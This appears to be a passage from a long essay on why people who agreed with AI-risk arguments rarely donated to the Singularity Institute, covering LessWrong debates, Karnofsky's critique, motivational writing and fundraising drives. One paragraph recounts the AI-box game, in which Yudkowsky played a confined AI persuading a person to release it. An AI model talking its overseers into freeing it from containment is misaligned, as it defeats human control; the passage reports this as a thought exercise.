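Members of the community also had a simpler explanation, weakness of will, which they often called by its Greek name, *akrasia*. It means failing to do what you judge best. Yudkowsky used the idea to defend the synagogue's public pledges, which he thought helped people who were less motivated than they wished to be. But saying that people didn't act because their will was weak may only restate that they agreed and didn't act. Weakness of will explains their inaction only if there is independent evidence of it, such as the same people also abandoning exercise plans and putting off their tax returns until the last night.

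### What people said when someone asked

In 2012, the LessWrong post *What are YOU doing against risks from AI?* asked readers who agreed with the institute why they were "not doing everything they can" for it. Even regular donors fell short of that demanding standard. About thirteen people gave a reason for not doing more, and several gave more than one.

| Reason | Replies (approximate) | Example |
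|---|---|---|
| Laziness, depression or weak will | 6 | One reply consisted of the word "laziness" |
| Earning or learning now, to help later | 4 | One person expected a high income and planned to give at least 10% of it |
| Doubt about the argument or the remedy | 4 | One thought a Friendly AI with a bug in it would be the worst outcome of all |
| Not knowing what to do | 2 | "I don't know what you believe I can do" |
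| No community | 1 | Groups of like-minded people were hard to find or hard to get into |

Taken at face value, the replies support weakness of will as the explanation. But one of the people who blamed laziness, and a depression that took the form of apathy, was a donor whom the post had cited as an example of someone doing a lot. If people who act and people who don't both call themselves lazy, laziness is a poor explanation of why only some of them act.

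The four who planned to help later may not have been failing to act. One said that Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, had persuaded them to do no direct work on AI risk and to succeed at something else first, so that they would have more to give. Another was studying for an actuarial exam and had not thought of that career before finding LessWrong. An observer counting donations in 2012 would have recorded both as people who agreed and did nothing. But people also say they will help later when they don't intend to help at all. Asking the four now, 14 years on, would be an easy way to check whether they did.

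The thirteen replies are a small, self-selected sample. Many readers disliked the person who posted the question. Some called the poster a troll, and one urged everyone to ignore the thread. People who had lost interest in AI risk were unlikely to be reading it. The post asked only for replies from people who agreed, so the four doubters were not quite its intended audience. Nobody blamed scope neglect or the bystander effect, but this is weak evidence against either, because people usually can't observe them in themselves.

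The post also pointed out that 180 people had voted for unfriendly AI as the most fearsome risk. The difference between a figure like this and the number of donors doesn't measure the gap between agreement and action. Someone can rank AI first and consider every danger on the list remote, or fear it greatly and think that the institute can't help. Someone else might rank pandemics first and still give to the institute because so few others do. A fair comparison has to match each person's answer with their own giving, and should also account for whether they thought a donation would do any good.

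The poster also complained that comments announcing donations to the institute collected 50 or more upvotes. Three years after Yudkowsky described donors who kept quiet, some were speaking up and being applauded for it. But upvoting takes little effort, and the poster objected that so many people did nothing more.

### Perhaps they were right to hold back

Yudkowsky ended his 2008 chapter with a warning about the kind of explanation he had just given. He wrote that any true idea you find uncomfortable will seem to match at least one psychological error, and he advised people to deal with an opponent's factual mistakes before diagnosing the opponent. The same rule should apply to people who agreed with him but didn't donate, which means considering whether they had a good reason before asking what was wrong with them.

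One such reader wrote *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010). The reader could follow much of the reasoning on LessWrong but had no way to judge whether the conclusions were sound. The reasoning might be a "castle in the air", with estimates resting on other estimates and none of them inspected by an outsider. The reader also asked why better-known thinkers such as the novelist Vernor Vinge weren't using all their influence to warn people, or at least giving the SIAI everything they had, and why the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wasn't worried enough to signal his support.

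This closely resembles the smoke-filled room experiment, in which a person sees that others are calm and stays seated. But as a commenter on Yudkowsky's bystander post pointed out, it isn't necessarily a bias to conclude that smoke is harmless when the other people in the room seem confident that it is, because they may know something. Minsky's calm was evidence if he had studied the question, but it was worth very little if he had never thought about it or was calm only because everyone else was. Neither the reader nor most other people could tell which was true.

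Yudkowsky replied that suspending judgement "is not a realistic policy". He argued that donors should account for doubt by using a lower probability in their calculations, then give wherever they expect a dollar to do the most good. He gave the reader a good deal of further reading, and said that scientists had no incentive to review such long arguments because doing so would bring them no prestige. A donor who had covered more than 3% of the institute's costs that year replied that it would very likely fail in every way, but that they had ruled out all the alternatives and would switch if somebody found a better one.

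The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander later defended readers like this one in his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He had once read crank theories of ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that on such a subject, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true. He argued that people who can't tell good arguments from merely clever ones are often wise to keep behaving normally, even when they can't say what is wrong with a strange conclusion. Some of the people who said they agreed that AI could end humanity may not have believed it, but only been unable to rebut the argument.

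Yudkowsky and Alexander disagree about whether a person who is confused about a risk can give a probability worth acting on. Yudkowsky thought people should try, since doing nothing is also a bet. Alexander describes a reader who has noticed that their estimates follow whichever book they read last, and multiplying such an estimate by eight billion lives doesn't make it more reliable.

### A critic who accepted most of the premises

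Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, clearly understood the argument. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit*, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He still didn't think the institute was a good place to give money.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead challenged him in the comments, arguing that a vote can be worth casting even if it has only a one in ten million chance of deciding an election. If some effort had the same chance of reducing existential risk by one percentage point, it would reduce the risk by one in a billion on average. With seven billion people alive, that would save about seven lives on average, before counting future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly achieve this much.

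Karnofsky said he would happily pay to remove a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. But he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed. He had only a story that seemed very unlikely, and he couldn't assign it a probability low enough to cancel out the enormous stakes. He compared giving on that basis to falling for Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your money by promising a huge reward that you can't quite rule out. Beckstead answered that you can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it lies above some low minimum. Karnofsky wasn't confident of any minimum for the institute.

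In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff. He told them he agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly one built first would be "astronomically beneficial", but he doubted the team and its approach. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as patents or commercial products, and suggested speech recognition as a harmless area to try. The staff replied that they were working on academic papers, but that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous. They agreed with him about Pascal's Mugging, and said the argument wasn't the institute's own, though people made it on the institute's behalf.

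He also asked whether substantially more money would let them do more, and they said they had no immediate plans for it. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000. Its staff mentioned projects that might need money later, and by January 2012 they had implied to Karnofsky that they could use more. But in early 2011, a supporter who kept their $10 because the institute didn't seem to need it would have agreed with the institute's own staff.

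His full critique came in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky made three main objections to the institute's case:

- Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that an AI's goals were Friendly, he put the chance of disaster on switching it on at over 90%. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
- The institute ignored the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it for a person to use or ignore. He thought tools were much safer, and that a powerful one could help to solve the Friendliness problem.
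- The institute's scenario needed many specific things to be true. He put the chance that its idea of Friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless at over 90%.

He was equally critical of the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and he saw no good evidence for its apparent belief that its people were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget. Yet he called reducing such risks a promising cause, and advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could later recommend grants to other organisations. He argued that withholding money from the institute was likely to serve its mission better than giving.

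Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, had read a draft of Karnofsky's post. He accepted that its complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In the comments on the post, he described fixes, including consolidating the bank accounts and having three or four people check them regularly. He had also called the institute's advisers, and most of them said nobody there had ever asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

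They conceded less on AI. Yudkowsky argued that calling a system a tool doesn't make the mathematics inside it any safer, because most ways of designing a very powerful system are dangerous and the safe ones are hard to find. Muehlhauser argued that someone would eventually build agents anyway because they would be so useful. He denied that the chance of making a difference was tiny, and thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to replace it. He said the institute had spent its time building a movement because it didn't yet have the money or the people for a serious research team. Jaan Tallinn, a donor and co-founder of Skype, had defended the institute's record on similar grounds in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), where he said its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem in the first place.

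Muehlhauser's concessions make it hard to treat everyone who held back before 2012 as biased or weak. Someone who agreed about the danger but distrusted the institute's management was right about the management, according to its director. His concessions don't show that many supporters held back for that reason. Only one commenter in the 2012 thread asked whether the institute was a good organisation, and the question appeared in the middle of a long list of philosophical ones. Karnofsky had spent two years looking into the matter, which most people who don't donate to a charity have not done.

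### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies that a different change would get supporters to act. If bystander apathy is the cause, asking one person by name should work much better than asking a whole mailing list, and asking a friend should work better still. If supporters are put off by seeing only objections, those who are shown a list of recent donors should give more. If they lack Salamon's habits, a specific task with a date should get them to act even if their opinion of AI or the institute doesn't change.

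Those tests need careful design because one change can work for several reasons. When a friend asks you personally, you are no longer one of many people being asked, but you also learn that someone you trust thinks the institute is worth supporting. To separate the two effects, the same friend could recommend the institute to everyone and then ask a randomly chosen half for a donation. Any extra giving in that half would come from being asked.

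Reasonable doubt is easier to distinguish. People who hold back because they distrust an organisation should respond to an independent audit, as Reinhart did, and should be fairly willing to give to a different organisation with the same aim. Better evidence about the institute wouldn't move someone who was apathetic. In 2012, doubters could have given to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, or opened the kind of fund Karnofsky recommended. Someone who did neither, and couldn't name anything that would change their mind, probably wasn't being held back by such doubts.

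## How did essays and fiction try to make the risk the reader's own responsibility?

While members of the community were diagnosing why supporters did nothing, some of them also wrote essays, and one very long novel, hoping to prompt people to act. They wanted readers who already agreed to feel responsible for dealing with the world's biggest problems, though several of the texts barely mention AI.

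Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of whether any of these texts changed what readers did. Some researchers and volunteers say in surveys that particular texts influenced their careers, but their answers can't show what they would have done without those texts.

### Trying harder than seems reasonable

In *Make an Extraordinary Effort* (October 2008), Yudkowsky distinguished a desperate effort from an extraordinary one. A weightlifter makes a desperate effort by straining as if their life depended on it. If they have to lift a truck, straining won't be enough, and they will need an extraordinary effort, which means doing something that nobody taught them and that other people may not understand. He thought this was more dangerous, because a creative idea that goes wrong can hurt bystanders, while a desperate lifter may tear a muscle.

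People kept telling Yudkowsky that it was futile to work on Friendly AI because corporations would build the first AIs and care only about profit, or because armies would build them as weapons. He disagreed with them about how AI would develop, but he was stunned that they could believe this and shrug. Others advised him to get a doctorate and publish ordinary papers first, much as Medina had in 2004. Yudkowsky expected that to take at least ten years, and doubted that humanity could survive if everyone did everything in the normal way. But he wrote that he would be a fool to make plans that needed even 10% of people to leave their comfort zone.

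Yudkowsky's next essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, is about people who make an effort so that they can say they tried. For example, someone might brainstorm for five minutes and reject every idea, which is enough to say they tried. He wanted readers to aim to succeed instead, while remembering all the reasons they would probably fail. He called a problem "impossible" when nobody could see a way to solve it, which may change after a year or five of study.

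He illustrated this with a game in which he played an AI locked inside a computer and tried to talk another person into letting it out. He won the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20. When people began offering thousands of dollars, he played three more, winning one and losing two. He then stopped because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He advised readers to keep this kind of effort for very special occasions.

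Some commenters on the first essay objected. One replied that results depend on getting cause and effect right, not on how hard you work. Another thought that daring experiments fitted badly with a project that had to get Friendly AI right the first time. Yudkowsky had praised the Japanese for having a word, *isshokenmei*, for a desperate all-out effort. A commenter with experience of Japan pointed out that children there hear it from nursery school on, and that it now means little more than "try your best". English-speaking readers might get used to calls for desperate effort in the same way.

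When people asked how likely anyone was to build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky wrote, he didn't know how to give a number, and he thought it might be justified to refuse to use probabilities at all. A donor choosing between the institute and another charity needs some estimate, though a researcher who is going to work on the problem either way may not. Two years later, Yudkowsky himself told a doubtful reader to use a lower probability and calculate. The two essays also gave most supporters nothing to do, because extraordinary effort can help a mathematician attack an unsolved problem but makes no difference to a donation of $10 a month.

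### Arithmetic instead of feeling

Yudkowsky's slogan for making decisions about large numbers of lives was "shut up and multiply". He defended it in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, which a later repost in the *[SEQ RERUN]* series dates to 28 January 2008. The essay describes an experiment in which two Israeli psychologists asked some people to help pay for life-saving treatment for a group of eight sick children, and others to help pay for treatment for one child from the group. The total cost was the same in both cases, but people gave far more to the single child.

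Yudkowsky argued that nobody can defend this as a moral judgement, because it would mean that saving a child becomes less worthwhile when seven others are saved too. He concluded that the feeling is wrong because the brain doesn't multiply, and that people should do the sum on paper and act on the result. For example, $100 spent on one project that saves 50,000 people does more good than $20 spent on each of five projects that save 5,000.

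This is sound advice for choosing between projects if the numbers are reliable, but it is less obviously useful to someone who hasn't decided to give anything. A fundraiser who accepted the Israeli study's findings would show people one child, because that gets them to give. Yudkowsky was asking readers to overrule the feeling that makes such appeals work, and he had nothing comparable to replace it with. He seems to have seen the difficulty, since he joked that he was describing only one study because eight would probably have less impact.

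Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, tried to build a bridge from the feeling to the arithmetic. In his 2014 essay *On caring*, a student called Daniel meets a fundraiser collecting for oil-soaked birds after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Daniel imagines one bird flopping at his feet, and decides he would spend three minutes washing it, or $3 to have somebody else do so. Then he multiplies by the number of birds, and finds with growing horror that he cares about them to the tune of at least two months' hard work or $50,000. (At $3 a bird, $50,000 covers about 16,700 birds. Washing them would take over 830 hours, so Daniel's two months would have to consist of nearly 14-hour days with no weekends.)

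Daniel then applies the same reasoning to hunger, disease, war and the future of humanity. He can't pay for all of it. He used to ignore most causes because they weren't his problem. Now "everything is his problem", and he has to ask which comes first. Soares added that famous altruists have learned not to rely on their feelings, which are no stronger than other people's. This might help a reader who agrees that AI could kill everyone, feels little about it, and concludes that they aren't the sort of person who helps.

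The essay has three other characters. Alice gives $20 to Doctors Without Borders because a fundraiser corners her in the street. Bob gives $100 to a charity for the disease ALS after a friend challenges him on Facebook, and Christine gives a few hundred dollars because her sorority is competing with another one. Soares thought these motives were fine but had little to do with the causes. Daniel, who has understood the arithmetic, gives nothing to the birds or to the other two causes. Soares only hopes that Daniel will later discover something like effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. All four characters are invented, so they aren't evidence. But personal requests and the company of others also helped bring real people to the Dutch peace demonstrations, and an essay that people read alone can't provide either.

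Soares wrote that he didn't really know yet what readers should do, but suggested MIRI, GiveWell, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Giving What We Can pledge as a start.

Some readers don't accept the starting point. *On 'On Caring'* is a friendly reply by someone who finds most people fairly happy, feels little for people who don't exist yet, and is indifferent between a world of 800 million and one of 80 billion. A life spent on mathematics or novels seems as reasonable to this writer as one spent reducing suffering, so the writer thinks it is fine to give now and then. The writer still wants to do good, mainly because unsolved problems are annoying and fixing a broken system is satisfying. These views don't justify ignoring AI risk, which threatens people alive today as well as future generations. But they suggest that an essay about feeling responsible for the world's problems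 will fail to persuade some people whom a different essay might reach.

One LessWrong regular pointed out that Soares's multiplication can be reversed. A person who feels very little about billions of strangers could divide that feeling by the number of strangers and conclude that they hardly care about any one of them. Both calculations are consistent. Many people wish they cared more about strangers and few wish they cared less, which favors Soares's version, but that preference doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

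### A hero who can't hand over the job

From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) online, a novel in which Harry has grown up with a scientist and investigates magic by experiment. In chapter 75 his friend Hermione, who has been protecting other girls from bullies, thinks her job is done once she has told a teacher, Professor McGonagall. Harry disagrees. He says that under what he calls heroic responsibility, "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault," and that neither following the rules nor trying your best is an excuse. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* page defines it as a responsibility to get the job done without shifting any of that responsibility on to others.

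This directly challenges the bystander's hope that somebody else is dealing with the problem. For someone who supports the cause in principle, voting in a poll for unfriendly AI as the most fearsome risk is much like telling Professor McGonagall. Fiction may also have an advantage over an essay, because readers spend hundreds of thousands of words with a character who acts this way and can enjoy imagining themselves in his place. But the novel is about magic and reasoning, so readers had to apply the lesson to AI themselves. Yudkowsky also warned them that his characters' views might not be his own.

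Heroic responsibility sets no limit on what people feel responsible for. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that Osama bin Laden could have decided that leading a global jihad wasn't his job. Campaigners who do whatever it takes to get houses built are taking heroic responsibility, and so are neighbours who do whatever it takes to block them. A person who believes that humanity's survival depends on them, and that rules are no excuse, could do great harm if they are mistaken. Yudkowsky was aware of this danger. In the published collection of his essays, the one after his defence of multiplying is called "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)".

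Other critics have objected that Harry's world suits lone heroes. Magical Britain is tiny, and one clever boy can transform it, whereas reducing a real risk usually takes many people who trust each other to do their parts.

Effective altruists discussed a related worry in the comments on *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*. One had the impression that most people who call themselves effective altruists don't give much weight to their impact when they choose a job or a donation, but agreed that for those who do, heroic responsibility can mean going overboard. If that is right, the chapter's pressure might benefit people who do nothing, but they can easily ignore it. The readers most likely to take Harry's words to heart are conscientious people who may already be doing too much.

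Yudkowsky also used the novel's popularity to raise money. In the summer of 2011, when a Singularity Institute fundraising drive stood at $39,000, he promised to release chapters every five days instead of every six if it reached $50,000, and every three days if it met its full target of $125,000 in matched gifts. Any money this brought in is weak evidence that the story had taught readers responsibility, because they could have donated just to get the next chapter sooner.

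Later he promoted the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. HPMOR's *Progress Report, Mar 2014* (2014) explains that the workshops made money but not enough to cover CFAR's other work, and asks readers to donate. According to HPMOR's *Author’s Note Ch. 97*, someone was sending free printed copies to talented young people in science and mathematics, and wanted testimonials and help with distribution. Testimonials come from readers who liked the book. If there were more suitable students than copies, giving the copies out by lottery would have been an easy way to find out whether the book changed anyone's career.

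### The hour before the exam

On 11 December 2009, Yudkowsky filmed answers to questions from LessWrong readers, according to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. One reader asked whether he really believed that an intelligent person had only two legitimate occupations: working directly on the singularity, or making as much money as possible on Wall Street and donating everything beyond minimal living expenses. The reader also asked whether anyone was still allowed to be a Beethoven or to write science fiction for a living.

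A reader's *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A* records Yudkowsky's full answer, which was yes, "with a number of little details added". The first was that giving away everything but the bare minimum "may or may not be sustainable for you". He imagined someone who earns $500,000 a year and keeps $50,000. He thought they should keep $100,000 instead, because more people would be willing to follow their example, even though their donation would fall from $450,000 to $400,000. On those figures, one extra donor for every eight would make up the difference. He wasn't asking for this much, since no donor on Wall Street came anywhere near it. He wanted more people who could earn a lot to do so and give a substantial fraction.

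The part that people remember came only after that: "This is crunch time for the entire human species." He compared the present to the hour before a final exam, except that it might last for decades, and said that a whole intergalactic civilisation depended on the result. He argued that nobody who faced this could justify trading any of that future for present pleasures. In the same sentence, he said that very few people can live that way, and "I'm not one of them myself." He said he held doors open for old ladies because he stopped functioning properly if he tried to be an altruist only in theory.

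He then limited that permission, saying that spending your whole life making art to inspire people to fight global warming would go much too far in forgetting what was at stake. He asked listeners to imagine that everything has turned out well and a teenager wants to know what they did at the most important moment in history. They mention the art, and the teenager asks what global warming is.

The imagined teenager makes people judge their present lives by how they will look later, which is harder to put off than a general duty to humanity. But urgency usually works best with a deadline, and intense effort is hard to sustain for ten or thirty years. Giving 10% of one's income for thirty years adds up to three years' income, twice as much as giving half for three years and then quitting from exhaustion.

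Yudkowsky also tried to explain why people kept asking whether they could give something other than money. Paying someone even a dollar for a favour can make them less cooperative, because it turns a kindness into a transaction, and he thought a similar confusion affected charitable giving. He wanted people to see money as stored hours of work, and so to do whatever they were best at and pay the institute to employ someone better suited to AI research. This is hard to square with Harry's rule against handing over responsibility. Perhaps a donor can hand over the research but still take responsibility for checking that it is done well, as Reinhart did when he read the institute's tax filings.

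### How it sounded to outsiders

In the same interview, a reader asked what would happen to Friendly AI research if Yudkowsky died in a meteorite accident. He answered that Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff, a research colleague, would have the task of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up, because Yudkowsky knew of nobody else at the time who could do the job.

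A graduate student in pure mathematics quoted this answer in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) as an example of what was going wrong. The student wanted many of the smart people they had met to take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find him credible, and the student believed they were now less inclined to think about the subject than if they had never heard of him. When people hear a grand claim they can't check, they tend to suspect the speaker of seeking status, and their dislike spreads to everything else the speaker supports. The student thought this did enough damage that donating to the institute made things worse overall, and advised donors not to give until its staff were more careful.

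The quotation left out Yudkowsky's more modest remark that Herreshoff might develop far enough to replace him, which he said would be very nice. But the critic had identified a real drawback of the community's style of motivation. Believing that a problem is yours alone to solve may motivate you, but it can sound like delusions of grandeur to a stranger.

Carl Shulman accepted that the institute had done some harm of this kind but thought its overall effect was positive. Vassar, as the student understood him, thought that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be much use anyway. A new commenter's account made Vassar's view hard to believe. The commenter enjoyed contrarian ideas, cared little about academic respectability, and had come to take existential risk more seriously because of Yudkowsky and others. But they kept noticing "red flags", and after a public row in which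 a popular contributor left, they wondered whether to associate with the site at all. Other commenters went through published checklists for spotting cults and disagreed about how many items LessWrong met.

Readers were also interested in how the leaders lived. One offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's pay turned out to be far above that of researchers at similar nonprofits. Another looked up the institute's tax form and found that Yudkowsky had received $88,610 in 2008, compared with a median income of $69,000 in his town. This didn't settle the bet, which was about pay at similar nonprofits. His pay was an ordinary professional income in an expensive area, but far above the minimal living expenses in the Wall Street question. He had already admitted that he couldn't live by the strictest version of his argument. Supporters could reasonably take that as evidence about how much they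 would manage themselves, though it doesn't make the argument false.

In a note added to the post in February 2014, the author wrote that it had rested on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, that the concerns were legitimate but had mattered less than the author had thought, and that the criticisms "don't apply to MIRI as presently constituted." The post's evidence was one person's impression of their acquaintances, so it didn't show how many potential supporters the institute had lost. An experimenter could test for such a loss by giving two random groups the same argument about AI, including the meteorite answer for only one group, and asking both for a donation.

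### Guilt, and trying to do without it

Telling people that everything is their problem is likely to make some of them feel guilty. In the 2009 interview, Yudkowsky called weakness of will his "Great Bugaboo" and said he still felt guilty about how much rest he needed. When he researched Friendly AI with Herreshoff, they would work for four to six hours and then take the whole next day off. He felt no guilt about those days off, because he had found that he couldn't do the work two days running.

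In the 2012 LessWrong thread that asked supporters why they weren't doing more, one person replied, "I'm not doing more because I am weak", and said this was a main reason for wanting to become stronger. "I want to become stronger" is a motto from Yudkowsky's essays. The person had evidently absorbed the essays' language about effort and was using it to explain not doing more.

Stories like these don't show how often moral pressure leads to anxiety or burnout. A survey that found high rates of either among LessWrong readers or effective altruists wouldn't show that the texts were the cause, because they may attract people who were already struggling. Yudkowsky suspected this, saying that many people who liked his writing seemed to be like him, very reflective and analytic but with "mysterious trouble executing and getting things done". Separating the two explanations would take a randomised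 trial that followed new readers for a year or more and recorded both what they gave and how they felt.

Soares wrote in *On caring* that guilt didn't seem like a good long-term motivator and that he would rather people joined the effort proudly. The following year he began "Replacing Guilt", a long series of blog posts about finding motivation other than guilt. In one exercise, a person who thinks "I should work on this tonight" imagines being free not to and considers what would happen. If they still want the result, they can work for that reason; otherwise, they can do something else without reproaching themselves. He also advised people to treat a wasted evening as information about how they work, and to put only as much effort into a task as their goal requires.

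This approach probably suits people who care about the problem but have turned it into a chore. It could also lose some supporters, because someone who drops every "should" may find that they never much wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe and only felt that a good person would. Soares was counting on most of his readers to find something they did care about. His later advice also conflicts slightly with *On caring*, where he wrote that changing the world takes "a certain sort of desperate perspective". Many LessWrong readers seem to have wanted a correction. The 2020 essay "Pain is not the unit of Effort" argues that how much something hurts is a poor measure of how hard you are trying. It collected 605 points on the site, according to LessWrong's list of posts on heroic responsibility.

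### When failure looks likely

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI was adopting a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". TIME (2023) reported that he had admitted defeat and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. The magazine said the announcement was not an April Fools' joke, and noted that MIRI didn't match its employees' retirement savings, which a spokesperson attributed to its expectations about AI. The post itself was less clear. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is a joke, and Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, or at least that it is a preview of what he might need to say later.

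Yudkowsky meant the strategy to give people a reason to keep working if they no longer expected to succeed. They would aim to make humanity's failure more dignified, by which he meant raising the odds of survival, however low those were. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. He proposed measuring dignity on a logarithmic scale, with each doubling of the odds counting as one unit. Going from a chance of 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds about as much dignity as going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2.

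The second improvement saves more than 1,600 times as many lives in expectation as the first, so someone deciding by expected value should not treat them as equal. But the scale is sensible for tracking progress if many efforts combine. Ten doublings of the odds would raise a chance of 1 in 10,000 to about 9%. Yudkowsky also hoped that accepting a bleak estimate would keep people honest. Someone who can't bear to expect failure may make several convenient assumptions and end up working on a plan that doesn't fit the real world.

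He had warned of the opposite danger in 2008, in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, where he wrote that people who believe deep down that they will fail don't hold themselves to a high enough standard and try only for the sake of having tried. At least one critic in 2022 seems to have had the older essays in mind. Eleven days after the announcement, a LessWrong post whose title began "Rationalist Should Win. Not Dying with Dignity" linked to *Make an Extraordinary Effort*.

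The Dutch peace marchers acted without expecting complete success, and a unit of dignity might give a discouraged AI researcher a similarly modest goal. It is much less persuasive to someone who supports the cause in principle but has never given anything, because a headline chance of 0% is a fairly good reason not to give the $10.

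## Did matching drives and public giving raise more money?

Nobody measured how the essays affected their readers, but a fundraising drive has a target, a deadline and a running total. Between early 2010 and January 2013, the Singularity Institute completed at least six drives and met the target in each. Five were matching drives of the kind Emerson had tried to arrange in 2004. On LessWrong, donors announced their gifts and other readers applauded. Meeting the targets doesn't show how much donors would have given without the match or the applause.

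### Six drives

For the first drive, five sponsors put up $100,000 to match gifts that arrived by 28 February 2010. On 21 December that year, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts made by 20 January 2011, according to MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). Donors gave the full amount, and MIRI thanked them in *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011).

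About twenty backers put up another $125,000 that summer, according to MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). Donors reached the target two days before the 31 August deadline, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011).

The next drive went less smoothly. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) sought $100,000 by 20 January 2012 for a new website, research papers and a bigger Summit, and mentioned no match. Partway through, Louie Helm, who worked for the institute, appealed to LessWrong in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). One fairly regular donor, who had given the week before, replied that they first heard of the drive from the post, and gave again. The institute kept the drive open for an extra month and raised $143,048.84 from 101 donors,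 according to MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012). The average gift was about $1,416, far above the $10 gifts of 2004.

MIRI's *2012 Summer Singularity Challenge Success!* (2012) reports that donors used up a $150,000 match in July 2012. On 6 December, MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) announced a drive that would match $115,000 in donations by 5 January, a deadline the institute later moved to 20 January. With about 11 days left, a worried reader noticed that the progress bar was less than a third full, and someone replied that most of the money normally comes in at the last minute. Most of it did come in late, and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reports that the drive met its goal.

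| Drive | Matching money on offer | Donors gave | Total with match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Winter 2010–11 | $125,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Winter 2011–12 | none announced | $143,049 | $143,049 |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Winter 2012–13 | $115,000 | $115,000 | $230,000 |

### Caring, fuzzies and utilons

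Two essays that Yudkowsky published in spring 2009 had already given many LessWrong readers a theory of why they should give money. *Money: The Unit of Caring* describes a lawyer who spends an hour volunteering in a soup kitchen, when the pay from an extra hour at the office would hire somebody else to work there for much longer. Yudkowsky allowed that the lawyer might need the soup kitchen to stay motivated, but he thought the best measure of how much people care about a cause is what they are willing to spend on it, compared with other things. When the institute thanked the Tallinn-Evans donors, it told them that "Money is indeed the unit of caring".

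The other essay, *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, distinguishes three things people want from giving: the warm feelings that come from helping ("fuzzies"), status, and units of good actually done ("utilons"). Yudkowsky argued that each is cheapest to get from a different source. Someone who wants fuzzies should help a person they can see, and someone who wants utilons should send a cheque to the organisation that does the most good per dollar, even if this feels like nothing. A single gift chosen to provide all three will probably be a poor way to get any of them.

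This is reasonable advice to a donor, but it leaves a fundraiser for AI safety with little to offer most people, because nobody meets a person the research saved. LessWrong users supplied the fuzzies and the status themselves in the comment threads.

### What happened in the threads

A commenter called Rain opened the discussion under *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) by announcing a gift of $2,700, "the current balance of my bank account". When others asked whether this was wise, Rain said they had a secure job, savings in stocks and bonds, and relatives who would help in a crisis. Someone else sent a cheque for $13,200. A student gave $100, and a donor in India gave $500, which "really pinches". When the progress bar stood at $8,500, one reader added up the gifts announced in the thread and got about $6,700, so most of the money at that stage seems to have come from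 people who were giving in public.

Some readers made their own small matching offers. One who had never given a significant amount promised $500 if somebody doubled it, and a commenter later reported giving $500 in response to another reader's $1,000. Someone else gave £10 because they had read that a small gift now would make them more likely to give a larger one later.

LessWrong users could also upvote comments, which earned the writers points called karma. One donor joked that they abhorred the institute but would love to turn money into karma, and gave $100. The donor's comment soon had 15 points, one more than an earlier comment announcing a £300 donation. Another reader wondered whether selling karma was an accident or a clever plan.

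Rain again gave their whole bank balance, this time $5,100, in response to *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). "You deserve praise," someone replied. "Would you like some praise?" Rain denied being an ascetic, saying that they had given only 26% of their gross income the year before and had a Netflix subscription. Another reader gave money but complained that phrases such as "now is your chance" created a false sense of urgency. The phrases made this reader worry about the "dark arts", the community's name for persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning. A third disliked finding $1,000 already filled in on the donation form, though they understood that it was meant to make people think of larger amounts.

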